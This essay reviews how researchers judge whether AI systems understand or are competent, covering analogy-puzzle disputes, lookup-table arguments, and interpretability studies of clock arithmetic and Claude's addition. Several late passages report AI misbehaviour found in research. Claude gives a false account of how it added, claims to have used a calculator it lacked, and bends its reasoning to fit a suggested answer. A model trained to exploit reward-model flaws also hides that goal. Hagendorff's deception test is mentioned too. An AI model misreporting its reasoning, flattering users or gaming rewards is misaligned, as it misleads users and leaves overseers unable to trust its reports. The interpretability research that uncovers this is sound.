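In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave letter puzzles to 263 people and three OpenAI models. The puzzles used the normal alphabet, 28 scrambled ones and several made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse with the strange ones.

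Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled puzzles also test counting. A solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. People can look back at the list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to find each letter's position and solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping two letters where the intended rule was to sort them. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors followed such a rule.

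This experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. With code, GPT-4 could also reason in writing, but without code it had to answer with no explanation. The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from a type of puzzle where GPT-4 solved only one of ten, the one where it used code to measure the gap between letters.

Counting doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In puzzles where the solver completes a grid of digits, they moved the blank from the usual bottom-right corner to a random position.

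| | Blank in the corner | Blank in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, and replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its score. Perhaps a model trained to continue text does worse when the missing item isn't at the end. That would be another obstacle unrelated to the ability being measured, but neither side tested this explanation.

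Part of this dispute is about which system the researchers are judging. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it could mean for an AI system to understand something, distinguishes a trained model from an "embedded" one that can use tools or other resources. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 alone, and Webb and colleagues tested it with a tool. GPT-4 could be unable to solve scrambled puzzles reliably by itself but able to do so when it can run code, just as a student might need pencil and paper for long division.

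Newer models have less trouble with counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on which six models averaged 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it. On one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. This supports Webb and colleagues' view that a model can fail at counting because of how researchers run the test. But nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of 2026 on Lewis and Mitchell's full set of puzzles, so we don't know whether they still have trouble with the moved blank.

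The other recent results come from weaker models. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's Llama-3.1 70B became less accurate the more the alphabet differed from the normal one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found that, after two examples, two small models could mostly solve puzzles where the last letter moves forward. They had more trouble when the first letter moved back. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time.

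### When to accept an excuse

If defenders of machine competence can always blame a failure on another irrelevant obstacle, no failure will ever count against their view. Linguists also excuse people's failures on deeply nested sentences, but they have an independent reason. People's grammar allows any amount of nesting, and their limited memory explains why each extra level makes a sentence harder. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this distinction between competence and performance doesn't fit current language models, which leaves unexplained why they have more difficulty as nesting deepens.

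That objection is a good reason to ask for evidence of each obstacle, but it doesn't show that models face none. An excuse is more credible if researchers name the obstacle in advance, show that removing it helps, and check that the help didn't supply the missing ability. Hu and Frank do well by this standard, since they predicted that smaller models would suffer more and didn't give any model extra information about grammar. Webb and colleagues do fairly well, since their model still had to find the rule, but they didn't separate the effect of running code from that of reasoning in writing. The suggestion about text order would explain the moved blank, but it is still a guess.

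### The lookup table

Mechanistic chauvinism concerns machines that succeed. Suppose one program predicts how far an object falls by looking up the time in a table of past measurements. Another program uses the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Chen and colleagues imagine a test on which the table is right 83% of the time and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. They ask which program understands falling objects better.

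An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, while a model-based account defines it by what is inside the system, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. The formula contains that relationship and the table doesn't, so someone with a model-based account would favour the formula. Someone with an ability-based account might favour the table because of its score, but could favour the formula after testing a time that isn't in the table, such as 2.37 seconds. Only the formula gives a distance for that time, about 27.5 metres.

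In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with the next line. It could pass Turing's test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who prepared the conversations. Chen and colleagues consider this example close to the current debate over whether language models merely retrieve what they have stored.

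Nobody could build Block's machine. If each word in a 100-word conversation could be any of ten, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect his argument, which only requires the machine to be possible in principle, but it matters for judging real systems. If a program of ordinary size keeps succeeding on varied new problems, it can't have stored all the answers, although it may still rely on shortcuts.

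Block warned in 1978 that a definition of mind can be chauvinist, wrongly denying minds to beings because they are unlike us, or too liberal, granting minds to things that have none. He thought some popular definitions were so liberal that they would give a mind to the population of China if everyone there followed instructions that made them jointly imitate a brain. A definition of intelligence that required a human method would be chauvinist, and one that required only good conversation would be too liberal if Block is right that his table of stored replies is not intelligent.

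Millière and Rathkopf try to avoid both mistakes by asking whether a method is general. A model that had memorised a list of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones, but it would be competent if it had learned a procedure for adding any numbers, even one that no person uses.

Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count restarts after 12. They showed that the network represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by combining rotations. Few people would do the sum with trigonometry, but the method works for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

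Such a network can also contain both a table of memorised answers and a general procedure. It memorises answers from its training first, and these can interfere with the procedure even after the procedure has formed. Its scores on new sums then stay low until further training removes the memorised answers, so someone who tested it too early would conclude that it had only a table.

### What a different method tells us

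Even critics with no bias toward human methods have reason to care how a machine works, because a test covers a limited range of conditions and a machine with an unfamiliar method may fail outside them. For *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline or only open lines. The network was right 99.95% of the time on new pictures of the same kind, while people were right about 88% of the time.

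The network still did well when the researchers added edges to the outline or removed the surrounding lines. But when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, it did hardly better than guessing. People scored about 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

Psychologists think people solve this task partly by joining up the line as a whole. To see whether a machine could solve it without doing this, Funke and colleagues trained another network that examined only small patches of each picture. It scored nearly 90%. In these pictures, a loose end on a short line segment was a sign of an open outline, and the network could spot a loose end within a small patch. The original network probably didn't rely on this clue, because the two networks failed on different variations. The researchers had found one unhuman way to do the task, but they still didn't know how the original network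 did it.

If a person recognised closed outlines 99.95% of the time, we would expect them to recognise white ones too, because we know roughly how people see. We have no such reason to expect this of the network, so we need to test it on white outlines. A difference in method therefore weakens the case for trusting a system in new conditions, but it doesn't show that the system will fail. The clock-arithmetic network also uses an unfamiliar method, and it works on new sums.

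Funke and colleagues say that the network's failures don't prove it lacks the concept of a closed outline. In another experiment, they found that a reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared when they tested both under more equal conditions.

Their results also show that generality is a matter of degree. The network still worked after some changes but not others, and the falling-object formula works for any length of time but only where air resistance is small. Chollet argued that intelligence has to be measured over some scope of tasks. Similarly, anyone who calls a method general needs to name the range of conditions in which it works.

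### Whether understanding needs more

Someone could accept that a machine is competent at a task but deny that it understands anything. Chen and colleagues discuss two requirements that people might add to an ability-based or model-based account.

One requirement is the right history. Suppose an image classifier learned "class 949" from pictures of strawberries and now gives a new picture that label. On this view, the label is about strawberries because of that training. Or suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we think the system understands only the first Alex, we must be relying on its history, because its internal state fits both equally well.

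The other requirement is experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she probably means that her daughter hasn't felt love, not that she doesn't know what the word means. If some kinds of understanding require feelings, a machine without feelings can't have those kinds of understanding, however well it performs. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. They also suggest that experience might be necessary to acquire a certain kind of understanding without being part of it.

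These requirements may matter a great deal for whether a machine understands grief, but they matter less for whether it can add or recognise an outline. A system with an ideal history could still fail to recognise an outline when its lines turn white, and a correct procedure for addition gives correct sums whether or not the machine feels anything. So a critic who cites a machine's history or lack of feeling to deny that it understands hasn't shown that it is incompetent.

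If a model-based account has no requirement about behaviour, someone could count as understanding Newton's law of gravitation because their brain encodes it, even if they regularly misapply it. Most of us wouldn't say that they understand it. On an ability-based account, researchers can't observe an ability in full, so they have to infer it from a limited number of answers. The potemkin study showed how badly that inference can fail when a model defines a concept correctly but can't use it.

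It seems best to combine the accounts when judging competence. A competent system has to succeed when conditions change, and its internal workings are evidence of how far that success will extend. On this view, the formula's lower score matters little if people need predictions for times that aren't in the table. If they only need times that are in the table, the table is the better tool, although that wouldn't show that it understands gravity.

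### Lessons from research on animals

Researchers who study animals have long had to decide how much a creature must resemble people before they credit it with a mental ability. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for a mistake they can make. Millière and Rathkopf describe the mistake as defining psychological terms by the human case and exaggerating how well humans do. Researchers who make it hold animals to a standard that many people would fail.

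If a language model's failure after a one-word change to a problem proves that it was only matching patterns, the same conclusion should apply to people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem, such as one about whether soup will get colder, could make both people and language models much less accurate. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people averaged only 28.3% on sentences chosen to be difficult.

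Lewis and Mitchell expect a robust reasoner to do about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. People met this standard on the simplest letter puzzles. On slightly harder ones, their accuracy fell substantially when symbols replaced the letters, yet nobody concludes from this that people can't reason by analogy. But GPT-4 also failed when the blank was moved, a change that gave people no trouble, so it falls short there even when compared with real people instead of the standard.

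Ali Boyle, another philosopher, offers a way to use human categories without making them requirements. She calls them "investigative kinds", which Millière and Rathkopf interpret as templates for beginning a search. A biologist might begin with human memory when studying how Clark's nutcracker finds its buried seeds. If the bird stores locations quite differently, the biologist could conclude there is more than one kind of memory for places. It would be strange to say the bird doesn't remember where its seeds are when it can find them months later.

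Defenders of the human standard can object that language-based thought is a special case because people are the only confirmed example of it. But a single example can't show which of its features are essential. If birds were the only things known to fly, people might reasonably suspect that flight requires feathers, but they would be wrong to define flight that way, because the definition would exclude bats and aircraft before anyone had examined them.

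The objection is more convincing as a point about evidence. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests assessing AI with methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. Their brains all share an evolutionary history with ours, which gives researchers some idea of how to interpret an odd answer. Researchers know much less about how to interpret one from a language model, so before crediting it with a concept they should ask for more evidence, including success under conditions unlike those of its training.

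If the unusual failures of current models reveal a requirement for having a concept, this would be compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's position, because researchers would have discovered the requirement by studying how systems succeed and fail. Researchers could then check whether a future model meets it, whatever method the model uses.

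## Combining behavioural, computational and mechanistic study

Funke and colleagues knew what they had trained their network to do and how often it recognised a closed outline, but not how it worked. Pluralists would expect this, because they think that experiments on a system's behaviour, analysis of the problem it learned to solve and study of its internal workings answer different questions, so none is enough alone. On this view, human psychology is one guide among several, supplying some of the experiments and many of the concepts.

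Whether one approach is enough depends on what someone wants to know. A shopkeeper who wants a machine to add up bills only needs to test it on plenty of bills like hers. She needs to know more to predict how it will handle a new kind of bill, or to find out why it got one wrong.

### Machine behaviour and machine psychology

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) called for a science of how AI systems act that would include computer science and draw on other fields. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), Rahwan had wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, and he recruited 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, anthropology and evolutionary biology.

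Their inspiration was the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about animal behaviour: what it is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, and how it evolved. A songbird may sing to attract a mate, using particular nerves and muscles, after learning the song from older birds, and its ancestors may have sung something simpler. All four answers can be true at once, and a biologist who knows one still has to find out the others.

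Thilo Hagendorff later promoted a narrower field, "machine psychology", in which researchers test language models with the kinds of experiments that psychologists run on people. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe one of his experiments on whether models can deceive. In one scenario, a burglar asks where something is. Some larger models, including GPT-4, could come up with a deceptive strategy. The result is useful whatever goes on inside GPT-4, but the experiment mainly addresses what the model can do, which is only part of what Tinbergen would have asked.

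### One tool for each of Marr's levels

The most detailed pluralist proposal for language models uses Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, its procedure and representations, and the parts that carry out the procedure. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) suggest studying the first level with mathematical models of ideal solutions, the second with methods from cognitive psychology, and the third with methods inspired by neuroscience.

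At the first level, researchers can start from the training task, as McCoy and colleagues did, or compare a model's answers with the rules that an ideal solution would follow. One rule of probability is

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%, so someone who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is off by ten percentage points. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events, its answers broke such rules systematically, in a pattern similar to people's. Its answers to the same question also varied most when the probability was in the middle of the range, as people's do. These results show where the model departs from the ideal, but they don't explain why.

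For the second level, Ku and colleagues borrow a method psychologists use to study how people represent sounds and colours. People rate the similarity of many pairs of musical notes, and the psychologists then arrange the notes in space so that similar ones are close together. The result is a helix, like a spiral staircase. Notes generally become less similar as the gap in pitch grows, but notes an octave apart seem alike, so they sit one above the other. GPT-3's ratings also produced a helix, and GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the colour wheel. Neither model could have learned this by hearing notes or seeing colours, but people have written a lot about both. The ratings are evidence about the structure behind the models' answers, but they don't show that the models perceive anything.

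At the third level, researchers can use activation patching. They run a model on two inputs, copy the activity at one place in the network from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that activity probably affects the output. This has helped them identify "induction heads", parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head can help the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

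These examples suggest that each tool works, but they concern three different abilities. A stronger case for pluralism would show that findings about the same ability fit together or correct one another.

### Revising the concept

Millière and Rathkopf describe a cycle in which the different kinds of study could work together. Researchers use a human concept to design a test, then look inside the model to see what produces its answers. They may then have to split the concept, widen it or drop part of it, which leads to a new test. They can't start by looking inside the model, because they need some idea of the ability they are trying to explain before they can decide how much detail to include and where the mechanism begins and ends. Millière and Rathkopf judge a concept by how well it helps to explain and predict what models do.

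Researchers can complete part of the cycle by studying behaviour alone. In one test of whether children understand false beliefs, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. The child should realise that this person will expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

Ullman doubted that models could track beliefs because of errors they made on tests. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study in which many of these errors disappeared when the researchers stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model had often failed to work out what the person could see, so the test of belief tracking had partly measured a separate ability. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it represents beliefs or gets the answer some other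 way.

### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of the small network from the last section, whose only task was to add two numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network's method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour takes up 30°, so the hand is at 210° for 7 and 240° for 8. Adding the two angles gives 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer wraps round without a separate step because the angles are on a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this way of adding with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

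The network has no hand to turn, so it represents each number with two others, the cosine and sine of its angle. On a clock face with a hand of length 1, these are how far the tip is above the centre and how far it is to the right. The network combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

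Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle for one hour. For 7 and 8, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The tip of the hand is therefore level with the centre and 1 to the right, so the hand points to 3.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 3, scores 1, the highest possible. But 4 scores 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbouring answers would score even closer to 1. The network widens the gap by using several clocks at once, with a different angle per hour on each. If a second clock used 150° per hour, 4 would score −0.87 on it and 0 in total, while 3 would score 1 on both clocks and 2 in total. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five such angles, which they call key frequencies.

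They tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. Without the key frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before.

The researchers couldn't have inferred from a perfect score on these sums that the network used rotation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites research showing that networks can learn a different procedure for the same sums, which its discoverers called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock", and can contain several procedures in parallel. Knowing the training task wouldn't have been enough either. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the training settings researchers choose can affect which mechanism a network learns.

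Nanda and colleagues also studied how the method developed. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums and did badly on the rest until it had gone through its training data about 10,000 times, when it suddenly improved. The researchers calculated how well it would have done using only the key frequencies and found that this had been improving steadily beforehand, so the sudden change in behaviour followed a gradual change inside the network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains where the frequencies come from. In a similar network, the random values a unit starts with determine which frequency it ends up using.

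### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A network that only does clock arithmetic may be a poor guide to a language model, which learns to add while learning many other things. In a 2025 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

Researchers broke a model's activity down into "features", patterns that tend to respond to something people can describe. To identify the features involved in addition, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that was active for totals near 92 would appear as a diagonal band.

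The model added 36 and 59 using two paths. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92 on one path. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a total ending in 5 on the other. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. People who have memorised single-digit sums would recognise part of this, but schools don't usually teach them to combine the last digit with a rough estimate.

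The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one case, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6 plus 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out the minute at which an observation ended.

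A researcher who started from addition as taught in school would probably look for carrying and test the model on written sums. These findings are a reason to drop carrying from the definition, to test estimating the total and finding the last digit separately, and to include citations and tables among the test items.

Without this knowledge, a researcher could misread the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and a model that underestimated the total would give the same answer. But forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, and it only causes an error when the last digits add up to 10 or more. A bad estimate could also make the answer ten too large, or produce a wrong answer to a sum such as 32 + 45, where there is nothing to carry. If the tracing is right, the model should make some errors of these kinds.

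### Whether a model can explain itself

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the answer had come from the same features as in the shorter prompt, and they didn't carry anything.

The researchers think that Claude learned to add by picking up whatever internal method improved its predictions, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Newell and Simon could build theories of problem solving partly on what people said while they worked. Anyone who does the same with a language model needs some way to check its explanations. People's accounts need checking to some extent too, since, as Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

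In the same report, the researchers found that the reliability of written reasoning varies even when the model produces it before the answer, so that the answer can depend on it. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal steps matched the ones it wrote down. On another involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one.

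In a third example, they asked for five times that cosine and said that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, Claude's reasoning led to that one instead. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not affect the final answer. By tracing the steps inside the model, the researchers had worked out which piece of reasoning a hint would influence.

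Training can also teach a model not to mention its goal. Researchers trained another model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they checked, but in only one of 100 cases when the same messages weren't part of a conversation. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing features related to the flaws reduced the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so it is unclear whether they could have discovered it this way.

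An indirect question can sometimes reveal associations that a direct question misses, without any access to a model's internal activity. When Ku and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it warned against stereotypes. They then adapted a test that psychologists use for associations people may not admit to, and asked the model to pair words with either "Julia" or "Ben". It often paired "home", "parent" and "wedding" with Julia, and "office", "management" and "salary" with Ben. A human test was a good starting point here because people also have reasons to give acceptable answers to direct questions.

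Later evidence suggests that some self-reports are more reliable than Claude's account of addition. In the 2026 study of a shared workspace in Claude models, replacing soccer with rugby inside the model changed which sport it reported thinking of, so the report did depend on the model's internal state. Perhaps models can report a word they are ready to say but not the calculation that led to it. This would fit both results, but two examples are far too few to establish it.

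For 36 + 59, the three kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| Evidence | What researchers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to many sums | How often the model is right, and on which sums | That different methods can give the same answers |
| The model's explanation | That it can describe the school method | The method it used |
| Internal features | The two paths and how they combine | Parts of the calculation that the tracing doesn't capture |

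### A technology instead of a mind

The work discussed so far treats the model as something like a mind whose abilities need explaining. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They think it is more accurate to see a model as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up, compares models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the first article, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

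Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this view well. People wrote the method down for other people, and Claude repeated it. The account is false as a description of what Claude did, but a child learning addition could follow it and get the right answer.

"Information retrieval" describes the answer itself less well. Claude could have seen 36 + 59 in its training text. But replacing a feature for the last digits changed the year in the *Polymer* citation just as it would have changed a sum, which is hard to explain if the model had only looked the year up. Farrell and colleagues could reply that markets also process information, since a price can reflect what thousands of buyers know even if none of them calculated it. That seems fair, but then calling a model a technology doesn't explain how it adds.

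A pluralist can easily accept this view as an account of what happens to human knowledge when it passes through these systems, which is a different question. But Farrell and colleagues also think it is a mistake to treat the models as agents at all. The addition studies can't settle whether the models are agents, because an agent and a non-agent might add in the same way.

### Levels from the study of vision

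Marr's levels don't refer to brains or people, and he illustrated them with a cash register. Critics might say that pluralists are still using human cognition as their guide, because Marr worked out the levels while studying biological vision. But that origin matters only if the levels fit machines badly.

Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks make it harder to separate a procedure from the parts that carry it out. For example, the feature for a total near 92 is both a step in Claude's procedure and a pattern of activity in the network, and it isn't obvious which level it belongs to. They also cite researchers who doubt that many aspects of human behaviour can be explained in terms of function, and the same could be true of models.

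Hamrick and Mohamed mention two more gaps in Marr's scheme. One is learning, which the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio wanted to add as a level. How the clock network's method developed is one of the most interesting findings about the network, but Marr's scheme has no obvious place for it. The other gap is the social setting, which Farrell and colleagues think matters most. Researchers can fill at least the first gap by borrowing Tinbergen's questions, which cover development.

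Despite these faults, the levels help identify what is not yet understood. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people already understand the hardware a language model runs on, the program that turns its input into output, and the objective of its training. Yet nobody can predict everything it will do from the objective, the training data and the network's design. Much of what remains unexplained is the procedure that training produced. Keller and Eisenmann say that attempts to explain this procedure are still far from accounting for all of a model's behaviour and abilities.

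### Structure that does no work

Looking inside a model can also mislead researchers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern that carries information even though the network hardly uses it. In a mild example from the clock network, six frequencies were prominent where it first represented the numbers, but only five had much effect in later stages. Someone who examined only the first stage would have included an extra frequency in the explanation.

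The usual remedy is to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Nanda and colleagues did with the frequencies and Anthropic's researchers did with the citation. This is much better evidence than finding the pattern alone, but it has limits. In a related experiment on whether Claude recognises a name, Anthropic's researchers had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism. They also say their method often failed and they chose examples where it worked.

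Researchers can make the opposite mistake and miss structure that is there. Networks can learn multiplication on a clock too, but their method seemed much messier than the one for addition because it appeared to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition, and that one suited to multiplication reveals a simple method. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with powers.

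On a clock with seven hours, for instance, 2 × 6 = 5, because 12 is 7 + 5. The powers of 3 on this clock are, in order, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Adding the exponents 2 and 3 gives the fifth power, which is 5. Once the network has converted numbers into exponents, it can add them by rotation.

This case is evidence against the idea that looking inside a model frees researchers from human concepts, because what they found depended on the mathematics they brought to it. But the concept that helped them came from number theory, not human psychology, and had nothing to do with how people multiply.

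### More than a list of methods

*Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the links between AI and cognitive science, describes the cognitive foundations of AI as "conceptually fragmented". A critic could say the same of pluralism, because recommending several methods isn't a theory of machine intelligence, and a researcher could use all of them and end up with unrelated facts.

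Pluralists can answer that each kind of finding limits how the others can be interpreted. If the clock network regularly failed sums that rotation gets right, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. Claude's account of carrying digits conflicts with the tracing, and researchers have reason to trust the tracing because they could use it to change the model's answers. This answer works well for addition, where all three kinds of evidence concern the same few steps. It is harder to see what the shared steps would be for an ability as vague as understanding other minds.

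A combined account should also predict behaviour on new tasks better than any single approach. Ku and colleagues describe one encouraging case, in which researchers started from tasks that people do worse on when they think aloud, such as recognising faces or learning a category with exceptions. Models also did worse on versions of these tasks when they wrote out their reasoning, although doing so often helps them. The researchers used human psychology to find failures they would have overlooked if they had assumed that longer reasoning helps.

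Another case concerns invented answers. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude has features that make it decline to answer by default, and that recognising a name suppresses them. This suggests Claude should be most likely to invent an answer when it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named one he didn't write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Models guess partly because of their training task, and these internal features help to explain which questions they guess on.

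Researchers did not compare the prediction in either case with one made using only one approach. To do this, they could give one team a model's past answers, another a description of its training, a third the results of tracing its features, and a fourth all three. A fifth team could use only what psychologists know about people. Each team would forecast the model's answers to new tasks, including its mistakes. For addition, they could predict whether a wrong total would be ten too high or ten too low. Every team should have the same amount of time; otherwise, the team with all three kinds of information might win just by doing more work.

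If the combined team's forecasts were clearly the best, pluralists would have good evidence that the approaches inform one another. If they were no better than the best single team's, combining the approaches would have added little to prediction, though the approaches might still answer different questions. If the psychologists did as well as anyone, human cognition would be a better guide to that ability than pluralists expect.

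Outside researchers would have to run this test on models whose internal numbers are public. Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading systems don't release those numbers or the training data, so outsiders can often study only those systems' behaviour.
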